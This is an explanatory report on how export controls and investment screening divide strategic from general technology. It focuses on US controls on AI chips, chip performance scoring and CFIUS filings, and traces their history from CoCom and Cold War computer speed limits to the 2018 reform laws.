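# How states separate strategic from general technology in chip export controls and investment screening

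## How export controls and investment screening divide technologies

Export controls require firms to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Under investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies, and some governments also limit what their own citizens may fund abroad. States use both tools to keep technology with military value away from rivals. Since 2018 the United States has aimed them increasingly at China, and since 2022 it has concentrated on chips used for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make those chips.

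Governments usually restrict trade with a rival only in strategic technology, and rarely stop it altogether. Firms may sell, share or invest in this restricted layer only with permission, which the state often refuses. Everything else forms a general layer, open to ordinary trade. "Two-layered" is an analyst's description of this arrangement, not a legal category. A US licensing officer looks up a code on a list, a country on a chart and a buyer in a register, and never assigns a product to a layer. The answer can differ for two buyers of the same chip. The general layer is much larger than the restricted one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, only a "relatively small percentage" of the exports under its rules need a licence application.

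The hard cases are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. Viski (2023), in *The Evolving Landscape of U.S. Economic Security*, says that older control lists tied each item to a concrete military purpose, as with equipment for separating uranium isotopes. AI chips fit that approach badly, because the same chip can rank videos for a social network or train a model for an army. Viski argues that US controls since 2018 have covered technologies whose military use is often still vague, and that they are now partly meant to protect America's technological lead.

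In February 2024, a commentator in The Japan Times compared the world economy to a barbell, with a Western sphere and a Chinese one joined by a tube. The writer, "along with a lot of other people", had once expected the tube to be nearly as thick as the spheres, with restrictions only on sensitive high-end technology, but now saw it narrowing. This is one observer's recollection, not a measurement of trade, but the earlier expectation reflects the idea behind US officials' slogan "small yard, high fence".

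### What an AI chip does, and how regulators score it

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Many of these multiplications are independent, so a chip can do thousands at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for video games, work this way, and Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that this makes them better suited to AI than ordinary processors. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, added circuits called "tensor cores" that do little besides multiply such tables. Each of the first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

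The number of chips a country can buy matters as well as their quality, because the computing demand of large AI models is growing faster than chip speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that this demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, while they find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At those rates, demand grows by a factor of about 12 to 64 over three years, and chip speed by a little over 4. The remaining factor of roughly 3 to 15 has to come from more chips or longer runs.

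Computing speed also doesn't help while a chip is waiting for data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the computing chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) raises that rate by stacking memory beside the chip and giving it a very wide connection. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. To write one fragment of a word for a single user, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes. At 6,500 gigabytes per second, it can do this about 46 times a second, however quickly it multiplies. Memory bandwidth on Nvidia's chips has doubled only about every 3.3 years, and computing speed has grown steadily faster than that.

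Few firms can supply any of this. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design most of the leading chips sold outside China, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM. The chipmaking machines come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. A government with influence over one stage of this supply chain has some control over the finished chip, even if the chip never enters its territory.

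To decide which chips count as advanced, US regulators boil computing speed down to one score, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × b, where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. The formula includes the 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' speed figures normally count both already, so in practice TPP is the published speed times the bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

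Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from getting a higher score just by working on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score at both lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The score excludes the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip in the strictest US category. The H200 scores about 15,800, and the B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, scores about 56,000. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres, so that the controls also cover small but very efficient chips. Neither measure accounts for memory, so a chip with a modest TPP and excellent HBM can be more useful for running models than its score suggests.

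### Four tests for drawing the line

A technical measure is the most precise of the available tests. An exporter can work out from a data sheet whether a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. But such measures become outdated. US regulators once rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", until the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce concluded that it had failed to keep up with computer design. They explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the formula gave similar ratings to machines assembled from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised high-performance computers of much greater military interest. Designers can also make chips that fall just below a published threshold. After the first US limits on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia did this for the Chinese market,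 with versions that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical chips with slower connections or other reduced functions.

An end-use test depends on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, an exporter may need a licence for a component that it knows will go into a supercomputer in China, but not for the same component going into an office machine. This test comes closest to addressing what governments worry about. It is also the hardest to check, because the seller sees only the order, while the use happens later, out of the seller's sight, and can change.

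End-user tests instead depend on who the buyer is. The US Entity List is a register of foreign organisations to which specified exports, often including ordinary goods, need a licence. Exporters can easily check a buyer's name against the list, but a listed organisation can also easily set up a company under a different name. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in September 2025 that extended the restrictions to firms owned 50 percent or more by listed companies. It suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary is not restricted simply because its parent is on the list.

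The last test is where an item is going. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or country not allowed to have it. Customs officers can apply this kind of test at a port, but it burdens honest buyers in those countries as well as smugglers. It also does little to stop customers from renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country.

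Each test has different weaknesses, so regulators combine them. The five-country requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. (Recent US texts of this kind write "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones had "AI".) That provision combines an end use, a type of user and a technical measure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, so a buyer's description of its own business can decide whether a chip needs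 a licence.

### Which goods fall under US rules

The first step in a US export decision is to determine whether the item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything physically in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere, except items that other agencies control, such as weapons. They generally exclude published information, the results of fundamental research and the contents of patents, so a chip design in a company's files can need a licence when an open research paper on the same subject does not.

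Foreign-made goods can become subject to the EAR in two ways. One is the minimum-content or *de minimis* rule, which is based on the share of a product's value that comes from controlled US parts. For most destinations, the product stays outside the EAR if that share is 25 percent or less. For the most heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. Suppose a German firm builds a measuring instrument worth $1 million with $200,000 of controlled US components. Because the share is 20 percent, the firm can normally ship the instrument to China without US involvement, but not to Iran.

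Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, an exporter calculating a product's share of controlled US content generally counts only US components that would themselves need a licence, or a specific exemption from one, to reach the final destination. The same product can therefore have a high controlled share for one country and almost none for another. For some sensitive products there is no minimum share. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China come under US rules if they contain a single US-origin chip of a specified kind, and Morrison Foerster read the data-centre rule of November 2026 as having the same effect.

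The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how an item is made and can apply even if the item contains no US parts. A foreign item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. For example, an AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan falls under US jurisdiction if the production line includes an essential US-designed machine of the specified kind.

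The text of this rule in force in April 2026 contained eleven sets of provisions, each pairing a class of products with a class of destinations, users or uses. The set for advanced chips applies to shipments anywhere in the world, while the set for supercomputer parts applies only if the supercomputer is in China or Macau. Another set depends on whether particular organizations on the Entity List are involved, an approach the US government had used against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The rule is powerful because few advanced chip factories manage without American equipment and design software. Chips from a factory that used neither would fall outside the rule, which gives Chinese firms a reason to replace American tools.

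### From classification to licence

An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether it does, the exporter first classifies it by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List, as *Steps for Using the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out. The most advanced AI chips fall under the entry coded 3A090, and ordinary items that fit no entry go into a residual class called EAR99. Firms may classify items themselves or ask BIS for a ruling, but an honest mistake does not remove the need for a licence. The AI chip limits apply even to a chip that another entry describes better. When BIS revised those limits in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it added paragraphs to nine other entries to mark the items that also met them.

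Once the exporter knows the item's code, they check the destination. For most entries, a chart lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X where the two meet means that the shipment needs a licence. Some entries, including 3A090, have their own country rules. Even if the cell is empty, the shipment may need a licence because of who will receive the item or what they will do with it. These checks apply even to EAR99 goods, so an office printer may need a licence if the buyer is on a restricted-party list. Licence exceptions allow some shipments that would otherwise need a licence, but they seldom help when the problem is the buyer or the use.

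If a licence is still necessary, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. The policy also affects whether firms apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

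The H200 shows how these steps work together. It is subject to the EAR, and its TPP of 15,832 puts it in 3A090, so a sale to a company in Shanghai needs a licence. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS reviews the application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also ship from the United States, and the exporter must meet other conditions, including testing by an independent American laboratory. Without certification that these conditions are met, the application faces a presumption of denial. When BIS adopted the policy, that presumption also applied to H200s going to the same company's data centre outside China. On paper, a Chinese firm therefore had a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad, even though the system is meant to keep computing power out of China. The discrepancy makes more sense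 as the result of adding a specific sales policy to older restrictions.

### Screening investment

Technology can change hands without crossing a border, so export controls miss some transfers. A foreign investor who buys a stake in a chip designer may gain a board seat, access to engineers and a view of future products. Governments review such deals through inbound screening. In the United States, this is done by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can clear a transaction, demand changes or recommend that the president block it. Notifying CFIUS was long voluntary in most cases. Since a 2018 law, parties to certain investments have had to file if the target company produces, designs, tests or develops a "critical technology", and Viski points out that the definition draws directly on the export control lists. When BIS adds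 an item to its list, it can therefore also change which investments in the item's makers require a filing.

Outbound screening covers investment by a country's own firms and citizens in foreign technology companies. The main concern is what experienced investors bring besides money, which China already has in quantity: management advice, contacts, and a reputation that attracts other backers and staff. Export controls miss most of this because they don't cover help such as introducing a company to a customer. In 2023 the United States began to set up a programme for investments in China, Hong Kong and Macau in three fields, namely semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technology, and AI. Officials then had to define those fields for investments instead of shipments, and they could not use TPP to classify a young company that had no product to measure.

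## 1949 to 2017: Cold War lists and speed limits on computers

US officials have distinguished strategic from general technology since the start of the Cold War. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, the country's first peacetime export controls, and the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what the Soviet bloc could buy. The act was meant to keep technology from Moscow, but the Truman administration also wanted to keep steel and other scarce goods at home to hold down prices. A dispute over edible fats and oils nearly defeated the bill, according to a book review in Phenomenal World.

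### How CoCom kept its lists

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It had no treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that preferred not to publicize their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of restricted technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Each government then applied the lists through its own licensing system. A related body, ChinCom, covered China.

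A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc could ask for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily, or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. The other members could stop the sale. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists this power among CoCom's defining features.

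In practice, members approved many exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s there were thousands each year, and the United States was as eager for them as any other member. The Nixon administration let a US company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too.

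Crises created pressure for stricter controls. Some of the Soviet troops who invaded Afghanistan in 1979 rode in trucks from the Kama River plant, which had Western equipment that officials had classed as non-strategic. The United States then pressed its partners to tighten controls, even on personal computers.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1987 US intelligence analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers, which made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard.

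CoCom's lists already covered these machines, so the members had drawn the line in the right place but failed to enforce it. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French defended their sale by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". A firm that obeys the rules while a competitor breaks them loses the order without keeping the equipment from the buyer, so one breach makes the next more tempting. The Americans found out when they saw the propellers, by which time the Soviets already had the machines.

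### Know-how before products

Eleven years earlier, a Pentagon advisory group had warned about this sort of equipment. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force that wrote the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually known as the Bucy report. The task force argued that selling a product seldom teaches the buyer how to make it, while design and manufacturing know-how lets a country produce the item itself and build on what it has learned. A government also can't take know-how back once a firm has passed it on.

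The task force therefore wanted officials to concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how, and what it called "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one special item that completes an otherwise general-purpose production line. Computer-controlled machines for manufacturing and testing often fit that description. The important know-how for jet engines lay mostly in design and development, while for semiconductors it lay mostly in manufacturing.

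The task force drew two further tests from this argument. The first was how actively the seller helped the buyer, with a complete "turnkey" factory near the most active end of the scale and a plain product sale near the least active. The second was how much the export would advance the buyer's technology. The task force would have refused a technology that was revolutionary for the receiving country, but might have allowed one that was only the next step in the country's existing development. It put little trust in buyers' promises about end use, and rejected them entirely as a safeguard for know-how.

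Bucy's group also wanted to drop products without direct military significance from the lists so that officials could better control the important ones. Officials adopted the group's additions more readily than its deletions. The Pentagon drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and computer networking. This approach widened the controls because civilian and military factories use the same know-how. Bucy's group had encouraged some of this by arguing that even commercial computers should be controlled, because their widespread use would better prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

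By the late 1980s much of the establishment thought the lists had grown too long. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, headed the panel that produced the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). The panel wanted controls that kept technology from the Warsaw Pact without weakening Western economies. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, a news item on its work, puts the existing system's cost at at least $9 billion a year. According to a draft reported on by the Los Angeles Times, stringent controls benefited security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where the United States alone had the technology. This reasoning led to the call for higher fences around fewer items, meaning a short list strictly enforced with allies. The same advice reappeared some thirty years later as "small yard, high fence."

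### When the rival was an ally

In the 1980s, the competitor that most worried American chipmakers was Japan, not the Soviet Union. Krige and Daniels (2023), in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, argue that Japan's success changed what US officials meant by security. A military lead now seemed to depend on a commercial one, because profits from civilian markets paid for the research that armies would later use. Krige and Daniels call this idea "economic security". One result was the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988, which allowed the government to review foreign takeovers through CFIUS and block them. The law named no country, but the Reagan administration used it mainly against Japanese buyers.

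In 1984 an internal memo at the British computer maker ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" and raised the suspicion that controls imposed in the name of national security also protected US firms from Western competitors.

According to a review in Phenomenal World, Daniels and Krige's 2022 book on the subject divides an era of national security too neatly from one of economic security. The 1949 act supports this criticism because it served both purposes from the beginning. The motives are also hard to separate in the case of China. In 1983 the United States moved China into its most liberal group for export licensing, alongside Western Europe and Japan, and the value of approved licences rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985. The United States gained both a market for its firms and a partner against the Soviet Union.

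### Speed limits on computers

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of almost all computers to communist countries. This became unworkable once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT. The department then had to distinguish strategic computers from ordinary ones, and computers had features that officials could measure.

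Japan was the only other important maker of supercomputers, so the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they worked from a list of about ten machines, adding new models that exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with a threshold of 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s.

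In 1990, CoCom adopted a broader measure called composite theoretical performance. It combined a machine's speeds at different kinds of operation, adjusted for the length of the numbers, into one figure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate it from the hardware alone and use it to compare desktops with supercomputers.

From 1996 the United States also sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while states such as Iran and North Korea, in Tier 4, could expect a refusal. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and other countries where Washington feared weapons proliferation or diversion. The values below for 1991 and 1994 come from *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), and the later ones come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. Dates from 1999 on are announcement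 dates, and some changes took effect months later.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What the limit governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US-Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000; 2,000 for military users | Sales to Tier 3 without a licence |
| July 1999 | 12,300; 6,500 for military users | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users | The same |
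| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

For civilian buyers in Tier 3, the limit rose 27-fold in six years, which means it doubled about every 15 months.

### Where a limit makes sense

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months to work out for the Commerce and Defense Departments whether any such number could be justified. They started from three premises: that some important military work can't be done properly without powerful computers, that hostile countries have the skills to do that work, and that governments can control the computers. A limit depends on all three, because the first two give a reason to set it and the third makes it enforceable.

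The premises give a range for the speed limit. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that exporters can't effectively keep from a determined buyer, or of the fastest already available in the countries of concern, whichever is higher. The upper bound is the speed required by the least demanding important military use that needs more than the lower bound. A limit above this range would allow the export of computers fast enough for that use, while one below it would only inconvenience honest exporters.

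Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size, price, number in circulation, sales channels and ease of upgrading to judge whether it was controllable. By 1995 a buyer could get an entry-level multiprocessor from Silicon Graphics or Cray, sometimes through a dealer, for a few hundred thousand dollars or less. The buyer could later make it much faster by adding processor boards, and the maker might never know. The researchers assumed that such models became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped.

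This put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. One cluster of military uses, including acoustic sensor development and radar image processing, needed around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, needed 10,000 to 15,000. A sensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between 4,200 and 7,000. In 1997 the lower bound would exceed the first cluster, leaving a range of 7,600 to 10,000. The researchers expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the second cluster too. Some battlefield systems needed more than 20,000 MTOPS in a machine small enough to deploy, so a range might remain, but fewer and fewer uses would justify a limit.

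Most military work could already be done on computers below the threshold. Many of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. A first-generation nuclear weapon could be developed without any computer whose export could be controlled, and codebreakers could do a lot with networks of ordinary workstations.

The estimates were rough. Many of the military requirements came from asking American practitioners for the smallest machine they could manage with, but scientists with poorer hardware may write more efficient programs and so manage with less. The study also gave little weight to clusters, which are groups of separate computers working together over a network. At the time, clusters suited problems that split into independent pieces but did badly on problems whose parts depend heavily on each other, such as weather prediction.

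*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995, according to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for the study. The new general limit for Tier 3, 7,000 MTOPS, was at the top of the range. The limit for military users, 2,000 MTOPS, was far lower, at a level where control was impractical according to the study. That limit did prove impractical to enforce. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems machine without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese military, which later returned it. China allowed no American checks on delivered computers until 1998, and by January 2002 US officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

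### Why ordinary processors kept catching up

A new microprocessor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations were large enough to recover that cost. Supercomputer makers therefore started buying the same chips and connecting more of them. From then on, every improvement in office computers also made strategic computers faster, and the difference between the two was increasingly the number of chips they used.

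For example, the 2002 increase set the limit at about 190,000 MTOPS, the score of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. A single Itanium scored 6,500. By 2004 new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

India had already shown that buyers could use the same method. In 1986 it obtained a Cray for its weather bureau, under safeguards that kept other scientists away from the machine. Indian engineers then built their own parallel computer from commercially available processors, introducing it in 1992 as the Param 8600. They later installed Param systems in countries including Canada, Germany and Russia.

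A 1997 law made the lag worse by requiring the president to justify to Congress any higher notification level for Tier 3 sales and then wait six months, which Congress cut to 60 days in 2000. Congress's auditors complained that the government was raising limits because computers had become widely available, without working out which military uses it still needed to protect. In the Stanford framework's terms, officials were updating the lower bound but neglecting the upper one.

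### The measure that replaced MTOPS

In April 2006 the United States switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind used in scientific simulation. The rule multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = sum of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which are specialised to apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second, after weighting). A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops of raw speed and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5, three times as much. Officials chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

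The officials had considered including memory speed or the connections between processors, but decided that this raised problems of definition or required too much confidential data from manufacturers. They left out calculations on short numbers because cheap chips now handled these so well that the old formula, they explained in the Federal Register, could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. But AI chips get much of their speed from short numbers, so regulators had to count these calculations again when they wrote the first AI chip limits in 2022.

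Governments still had to raise the limit after the 2006 formula. They agreed on an increase in December 2009, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and the United States adopted another in 2016 under the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict, and they disbanded it in 1994. Two years later a larger group of countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no official target. Its 42 members now include Russia and India, but China has never joined.

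Wassenaar members keep a common list, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. They report transfers of listed dual-use items twice a year and refusals of the more sensitive ones within 60 days, but a member may still sell what another has just refused. This arrangement works tolerably for technical changes, such as the agreement on a new computer formula, but it is a poor way to restrict a particular country, especially since Russia has obstructed updates to the lists as its relations with the West have worsened.

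### How far the comparison with China holds

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom for US controls on China: narrow restrictions tend to spread, restricted technology gets through anyway, and the effort damages alliances.

The Cold War record only partly supports the claim that controls spread. Crises and the Bucy report led officials to lengthen the lists. But in the 1960s CoCom settled on a narrow embargo that worked reasonably well, and Washington later removed controls on personal computers and kept raising its speed limits. If a speed limit stays fixed, it restricts more ordinary products each year as computers get faster, so controls spread even if officials do nothing. This applies to AI chips as much as it did to workstations.

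According to the article, a CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure doesn't measure how much of the technology Moscow wanted it managed to get. The article also cites a Pentagon estimate that Soviet efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. For supercomputers, however, Goodman and colleagues found few cases of successful covert acquisition during the Cold War and called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

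Supercomputers were probably easier to control than chips because they were large, rare and dependent on the maker's technicians. For the same reasons, ASML's most advanced lithography machines should be much easier to control today than AI chips, which are small enough to smuggle in a shoebox. Export controls on China may therefore be too varied to judge as a whole.

The Soviet comparison is weakest on how firms use the technology they obtain. Soviet managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. In one chemical plant, they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and the number of turns. Chinese firms compete in world markets and have repeatedly mastered foreign technology, as in solar cells and batteries. They therefore gain more from a smuggled chip than Soviet firms would have, and lose more when they fail to get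 one. The article also suggests that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Its examples show Chinese firms making progress under the controls, but not whether they would have made more with a free supply.

The warning about allies is the most convincing of the three. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, yet they still fought over it. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to make British, French and West German firms break their contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline, but had to back down. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States has more leverage over chips than it had over pipelines, because so many chip factories depend on American tools. But CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, whereas US officials now negotiate with one government at a time. Chinese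 firms have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

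## 2018 to 2021: New laws, Huawei and wider investment screening

In August 2018 Congress passed two laws in one defence bill. The Export Control Reform Act gave the president broad authority over dual-use exports and, unlike earlier statutes, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let CFIUS review some minority stakes as well as takeovers, and made certain filings mandatory.

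Supporters of the investment bill had also wanted CFIUS to review some joint ventures abroad, which they saw as effectively acquisitions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Launches Rulemaking Process on Foundational Technologies* (2020). If an American firm contributes its designs to a joint venture, its Chinese partner may obtain them without buying any part of the firm. Congress addressed this through export law instead, writing into the U.S. Code a policy of regulating the release of critical technologies "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction".

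Section 1758 of the export law requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and missing from the existing lists. Officials must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would slow its spread. The Commerce Department must then require a licence for exports to at least the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The State Department proposes adding each technology to the control list of the relevant multilateral group, such as Wassenaar. If the group has not listed it after three years, officials may reconsider whether the US should keep controlling it alone.

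The exceptions resemble the Bucy report's distinction between selling a product and teaching someone to make it. Commerce need not require a licence when a firm sells a finished product along with the technology it normally gives its customers. It also need not require one for equipment supplied with operating know-how, if the buyer could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies.

### One classification, two decisions

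*Critical technologies*, a section of the eCFR (the government's online rulebook), defines the term for investment filings. The definition has six groups, and all but one (dangerous biological agents and toxins) come from export rules. The groups include weapons, nuclear items, section 1758 technologies, and Commerce Control List entries that the United States controls under multilateral agreements or for reasons such as regional stability. The definition excludes ordinary EAR99 goods and items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

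At first, a company with a critical technology had to file only if it was also connected to one of 27 listed industries. In October 2020, the Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, replaced that test with one based on export licences, as it explained in *CFIUS Final Regulations Revising Declaration Requirement for Certain Critical Technology Transactions* (2020).

When a foreign company wants a stake and a board seat in an American chip designer, the parties first check whether any of the designer's products or know-how is a critical technology. If so, they ask whether the designer would need a licence to export it to the investor as the end user, even if no export is planned. They ask the same about anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investor. If a licence would be needed for any of them, the parties normally have to file at least 30 days before the deal closes. The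 penalty for not filing can be as high as the value of the deal.

The rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), gives an example of how a buyer's shareholders can affect whether a filing is required. A company from "Country F" buys a US manufacturer whose technology needs no licence for export to Country F. But a citizen of "Country G", where exporting the technology does require a licence, owns 25 percent of the buyer, so the parties must file. One commenter wanted to raise the 25 percent threshold to 50 percent, but the Treasury refused because shareholders with less than 50 percent can also have significant influence.

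Export controls and investment screening can still treat the same product differently. Only three of the exceptions that let firms export without a licence also remove the duty to file, so a company may be able to ship a product to an investor's country without a licence but still have to report the investment. If BIS lists a product after the parties have signed a binding agreement, the new listing doesn't require them to file, although CFIUS may still review the deal.

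Whether an AI chipmaker falls under the filing rule depends partly on how BIS classifies its chips. Before October 2022, BIS generally controlled fast graphics processors only for anti-terrorism reasons, so making one did not in itself bring a company under the rule. BIS then added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, which listed regional stability as another reason for control. This made those chips critical technologies for investment purposes without the Treasury having to change its own rule.

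### The search for emerging technologies

This system covers only listed technologies. In November 2018 BIS began looking for new ones to add. Its consultation, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), named 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and "smart dust". The AI category included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition and "AI chipsets", and the microprocessor category included "stacked memory on chip". BIS was therefore looking at AI chips four years before it restricted them, and at stacked memory six years before its controls on HBM.

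Companies and universities objected that many of these categories were entire fields of research. Researchers publish much of their work on AI, and foreign laboratories study the same problems, so controls imposed only by the United States could drive away customers and scientists without keeping much from China. Many respondents wanted narrow control-list entries that allies would adopt too.

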